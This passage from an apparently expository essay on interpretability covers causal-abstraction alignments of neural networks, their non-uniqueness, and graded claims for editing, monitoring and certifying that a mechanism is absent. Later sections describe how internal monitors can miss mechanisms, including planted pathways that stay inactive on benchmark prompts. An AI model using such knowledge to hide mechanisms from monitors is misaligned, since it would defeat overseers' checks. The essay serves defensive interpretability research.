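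The definition does not specify what an internal state represents. For that, they use three conditions: the state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. In the toy network with activations $(v, v, 0)$ and an output that depends on $h_1 + 3h_3$, the neuron $h_2$ carries information about $v$ but fails the second condition, because the output does not depend on $h_2$. Egan (2012) similarly argues that Putnam's and Searle's implementations do not make computational explanation trivial once we consider what a system uses a computation for.

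The third condition conflicts with always preferring the highest IIA. Suppose a network treats two objects as equal when they are not, and therefore gives a wrong answer. If we added this exception to the algorithm, it would fit the network perfectly. But then the network would be following the algorithm correctly, and we could no longer say that it had mistaken one object for the other. To describe this as a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, although it fits slightly less well.

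### Prediction, several descriptions or one mechanism

Méloux and colleagues describe several responses to finding more than one explanation. A pragmatist would say an explanation only has to help us predict or control the network, so it doesn't matter if other explanations do so equally well. They think this view settles the dispute between Makelov's group and the developers of DAS, because each side wanted something different from an explanation.

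Stating the goals shows why the two sides could accept the same data and still disagree. But it doesn't answer the factual question Makelov and colleagues also asked, whether GPT-2 uses the MLP direction when nobody intervenes. Pragmatists also have to say which predictions they need, because success at one goal doesn't guarantee success at another. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that read a property accurately although steering along the same direction is unreliable, and circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on the test set but that are brittle on other inputs.

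A pluralist accepts several descriptions as long as they are compatible. Méloux and colleagues note that many philosophers of science hold this view about explanations that differ in purpose or level of detail. In their experiments, they kept the purpose and level of detail fixed to look for explanations that conflict. They describe most of the explanations they found in their first XOR network as incompatible.

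We can test whether two accounts are compatible by asking whether a single, more detailed description of the network implies both. In the three-neuron XOR network, Alice's and Bob's accounts pass this test, because the weights imply that exchanges along each person's line follow that person's formula. In the toy network, the weights imply that exchanging either $h_1$ or the line $u$, halfway between $h_2$ and $h_3$, controls the answer. But they also imply that the answer depends on $h_1$ and not on $u$ when nobody intervenes. A pluralist can therefore accept both claims about control without accepting that the network normally uses both $h_1$ and $u$.

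A realist wants to identify the one mechanism that is actually at work. A network can at least be described completely. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we have the kind of access to networks that neuroscientists can only imagine having to brains, limited mainly by computing power. The weights determine what would happen under any intervention, but not which combinations of activations to count as the steps of an algorithm.

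Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria for choosing between the candidates. They doubt that preferring the simplest is enough, because it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation for having one more node. They think it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. This requirement would count against $u$ in the toy network, because exchanging the neglected $h_1$ changes the answer. It would not decide between Alice and Bob, because both assign the whole layer to variables. A realist can therefore rule out some alignments but may still have several left.

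### Could the choice stay open forever?

Méloux and colleagues compare the problem with two formulations of classical mechanics. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, displaced by a distance $q$. The Lagrangian formulation describes the mass by its position and velocity $\dot q$, and the Hamiltonian formulation by its position and momentum $p$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2.$$

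Both lead to the same equation of motion, $m\ddot q = -kq$, so no measurement of the motion could favour one over the other. Philosophers use the term contrastive underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence supports two theories equally well although they seem to be about different things.

Alice's and Bob's accounts resemble this case, because we can translate between them and no experiment on the network would refute either. Most of the ambiguity in the earlier toy examples, however, came from incomplete evidence, and a further experiment resolved it. The line at 60° fits as well as $h_1$ when the inputs are −1 and 1, but fails once we add −3 and 3. The line $u$ fails once we hold $h_3$ at zero during the exchange.

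Even when a large model's weights determine the choice between alignments, researchers may be unable to find or run the experiment that would reveal it. Méloux and colleagues cite results showing that many questions about how networks work internally are computationally hard to answer. They also suggest that uniqueness may require unrealistically strong assumptions.

When the evidence cannot distinguish between several hypotheses, Joshi and colleagues suggest claiming what holds under all of them. For every line that passes the toy network's two-input test, replacing −1 with 1 changes the answer to 1, so we can claim this without knowing which line is right. The effect of deleting the component along the line depends on which line we choose, so a claim about deletion needs more evidence.

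### Four grades of claim

A claim about a subspace can be weak or strong, and the evidence it needs differs accordingly.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | If another alignment also passes |
|---|---|---|
| This subspace can control the output | Exchanges that change the output, including on new inputs | Both claims can be true |
| This algorithm predicts interventions on the subspace | IIA well above the no-effect baseline, for single and joint exchanges, on new kinds of item | Both claims can be true |
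| The network uses this subspace in normal operation | Parts that write to it and read from it on real inputs, and an effect that remains when normally silent parts stay silent | Further tests have to show whether the network uses one, both or neither |
| This is the algorithm the network runs | Evidence of use for every variable, a reason for the permitted maps, and tests of rival algorithms | The claim fails unless one algorithm rewrites or refines the other |

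Joshi and colleagues draw similar limits in an example about refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Researchers who can predict refusal from a layer's activations may say the information is present there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say this intervention works under the tested conditions. They may not yet claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

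Some results meet the standard for one grade of claim but not the next. Intervening on the direction in GPT-2's MLP closed almost half the gap between the two names, which shows some control, but it rarely produced the answer that the algorithm predicted. The eight-layer map for the random Pythia model predicted the results of interventions almost perfectly for familiar names but failed for new ones. There is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the direction in its running vector, because Makelov and colleagues identified the heads that write to it and the heads that respond to it.

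Researchers often try to establish use by deleting a subspace and seeing whether the network gets worse. If deletion does no harm, as with the carry subspace in Llama-3.1, this counts against use, although another part of the network may have compensated. But damage does not prove use. Removing the component along $u$ from the toy network's activations gives

$$(v, v, 0) - \left(0, \tfrac{v}{2}, \tfrac{v}{2}\right) = \left(v, \tfrac{v}{2}, -\tfrac{v}{2}\right), \qquad h_1 + 3h_3 = -\tfrac{v}{2}.$$

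Every answer is now wrong, although the network never relied on $u$. The deletion did the damage itself by activating $h_3$.

Chalmers mentions a related question from Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a brain-like system could change its conscious experience. Chalmers does not settle the question, but he holds that what the system would do in other circumstances is part of its computational organisation. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects this appeal to other circumstances. If we follow Chalmers and permit linear maps, cutting the idle connection from $h_3$ changes what the toy network implements, because $u$ no longer passes. Implementation in this sense therefore belongs to the second grade in the table, and a claim about normal use must go beyond it.

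### Grading a published claim

Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether the small network trained on hierarchical equality has "essentially induced the symbolic algorithm hypothesized by psychologists". They answer yes, citing the DAS result that the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results is a causal abstraction of the network.

The evidence for control is strong. Exchanges in the first layer nearly always gave the right output on the training pairs, even when each result had only two dimensions, so success did not depend on replacing half the layer at a time.

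The evidence for the second grade is also good, within limits. The algorithm predicted the effects of exchanging either result or both together. Sutter and colleagues later found much the same pattern with rotations, and the network handles objects absent from its training data. These findings support the claim that the algorithm predicts interventions on a linear subdivision of the first layer. The claim does not extend to the third layer, where rotations scored at chance and only non-linear maps did well.

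It is plausible, but less certain, that the network uses the learned directions. All the information about the objects in later layers comes through the first layer. This shows that later layers use the first layer, but not that they use the learned directions in it. A direction like $u$ could lie inside one of the two blocks. To exclude this, someone would have to repeat the exchanges while keeping the activations in later layers within their natural range, or trace which directions the next layer's weights respond to.

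This evidence does not support a claim of the fourth grade. The search compared only three algorithms, and one of them, which stores only the left result, is a simpler version of the one that fit best. None of the three stored "both pairs match" and "neither pair matches", though an algorithm that joined these two results with "or" would give the same answers. That algorithm might be a later stage of the one Geiger and colleagues found, or a rival to it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network implements *a* two-step equality algorithm under linear maps, which is weaker than the claim that it has acquired the algorithm psychologists had in mind.

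### Editing a model

Someone who edits a model wants a particular change in its behaviour, so evidence that an alignment gives control over that behaviour may be enough. Having several such alignments does not make the edit fail, and the editor can choose whichever has the fewest side effects.

The editor has to use the kind of intervention that the test covered. A perfect IIA means that swapping in values from another input works in that subspace. Deleting the subspace's contents or adding a fixed vector is a different intervention, and the lines in the toy network showed that it can have opposite effects for alignments with equal scores.

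The choice between alignments matters when an edit needs to last. Suppose we change the toy network's answers by editing $h_3$, and an engineer later removes connections that carry no signal on ordinary inputs. Our edit would stop working, whereas an edit to $h_1$ would survive. Further training could have a similar effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a good explanation should help to predict behaviour after fine-tuning, among other things, but matching the present network's outputs does not show that an alignment can do this. A lasting edit therefore needs evidence that the network uses the edited subspace on ordinary inputs.

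### Monitoring an internal variable

A monitor reads a variable while the model runs and raises an alarm at certain values. Because it changes nothing in the model, using it doesn't require evidence that the aligned subspace controls the model's behavior. The monitor has to read the variable correctly on the inputs it will receive, so any alignment that carries the information is sufficient, as long as the alignments agree on those inputs.

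In the toy network, monitors on $h_1$, on $h_2$ and on the diagonal between them all give the correct value of $v$ on ordinary inputs. On the unusual input with activations (1, −3, 0), the network outputs 1, which matches the monitor on $h_1$, but the other two monitors give negative values. Non-uniqueness is modestly useful here, because someone who didn't know which alignment was right could run all three monitors and flag any input on which they disagreed.

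However, the monitors can agree and still mispredict the network's output. On an input with activations (1, 1, −1), all three give a positive value, but the normally inactive $h_3$ makes the network output −1. Adding monitors of the same variable would not reveal this, because none of them reads $h_3$.

The choice of subspace also depends on whether the monitor should report a fact about the input or the value the network uses for that fact. Suppose the network computes $h_1$ incorrectly, giving −1 instead of 1, while $h_2$ is still 1. A monitor on $h_2$ would be right about the input but wrong about what the network will do. A monitor meant to catch the network's own errors therefore has to read a subspace that the network uses. BERT's "entailment" subspace poses a further problem because it held the two words separately. A monitor there would have to compute their relation itself, and might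 get it right when BERT got it wrong.

### Certifying that a mechanism is absent

Certifying that a model lacks some mechanism requires ruling out every place where it could be and every form it could take. Non-uniqueness weakens this kind of claim most, because finding and removing one match gives little information about the others. In the version of the toy network that adds both copies of $v$, deleting $h_1$ leaves every answer correct because $h_2$ still supplies the value.

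A failed search is also weak evidence that an algorithm is absent, since DAS can miss a perfect alignment, as it did for the left result in hierarchical equality. Allowing more flexible maps would reveal more alignments, but if every map is allowed, any network that solves a task and meets the theorem's other conditions can be aligned with every algorithm for that task. A certificate of absence must therefore state which maps, layers and subspace sizes the search covered.

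Tests on ordinary inputs can also miss mechanisms that those inputs never trigger. Chalmers insists that an automaton's rules for states it never visits are still part of the automaton, and the same is true of a network's untriggered mechanisms. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted, for example, were inactive on every prompt in their benchmark. Positive findings can have the opposite problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard worry that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to locate it. A certificate based on those inputs could then point to the wrong part of the network for all other inputs.

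Even when several alignments fit, we can claim that a layer does not hold a variable if we prove that no map could recover it. The first handmade XOR network gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same hidden activations. "A and not B" has different values on those inputs, so no map can recover it from that layer or any later one. Trained networks rarely allow such a proof, and Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the hierarchical equality network.

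For large models, a more realistic certificate would be an estimate of how often the search misses. Researchers could plant a known version of the mechanism in copies of the model, run the same search on each copy, and count how often it finds the planted version. If the search found 95 of 100 planted versions but nothing in the original model, that would be useful evidence that the original contains nothing of the same kind. It would be much weaker evidence against mechanisms that work differently from the planted ones.
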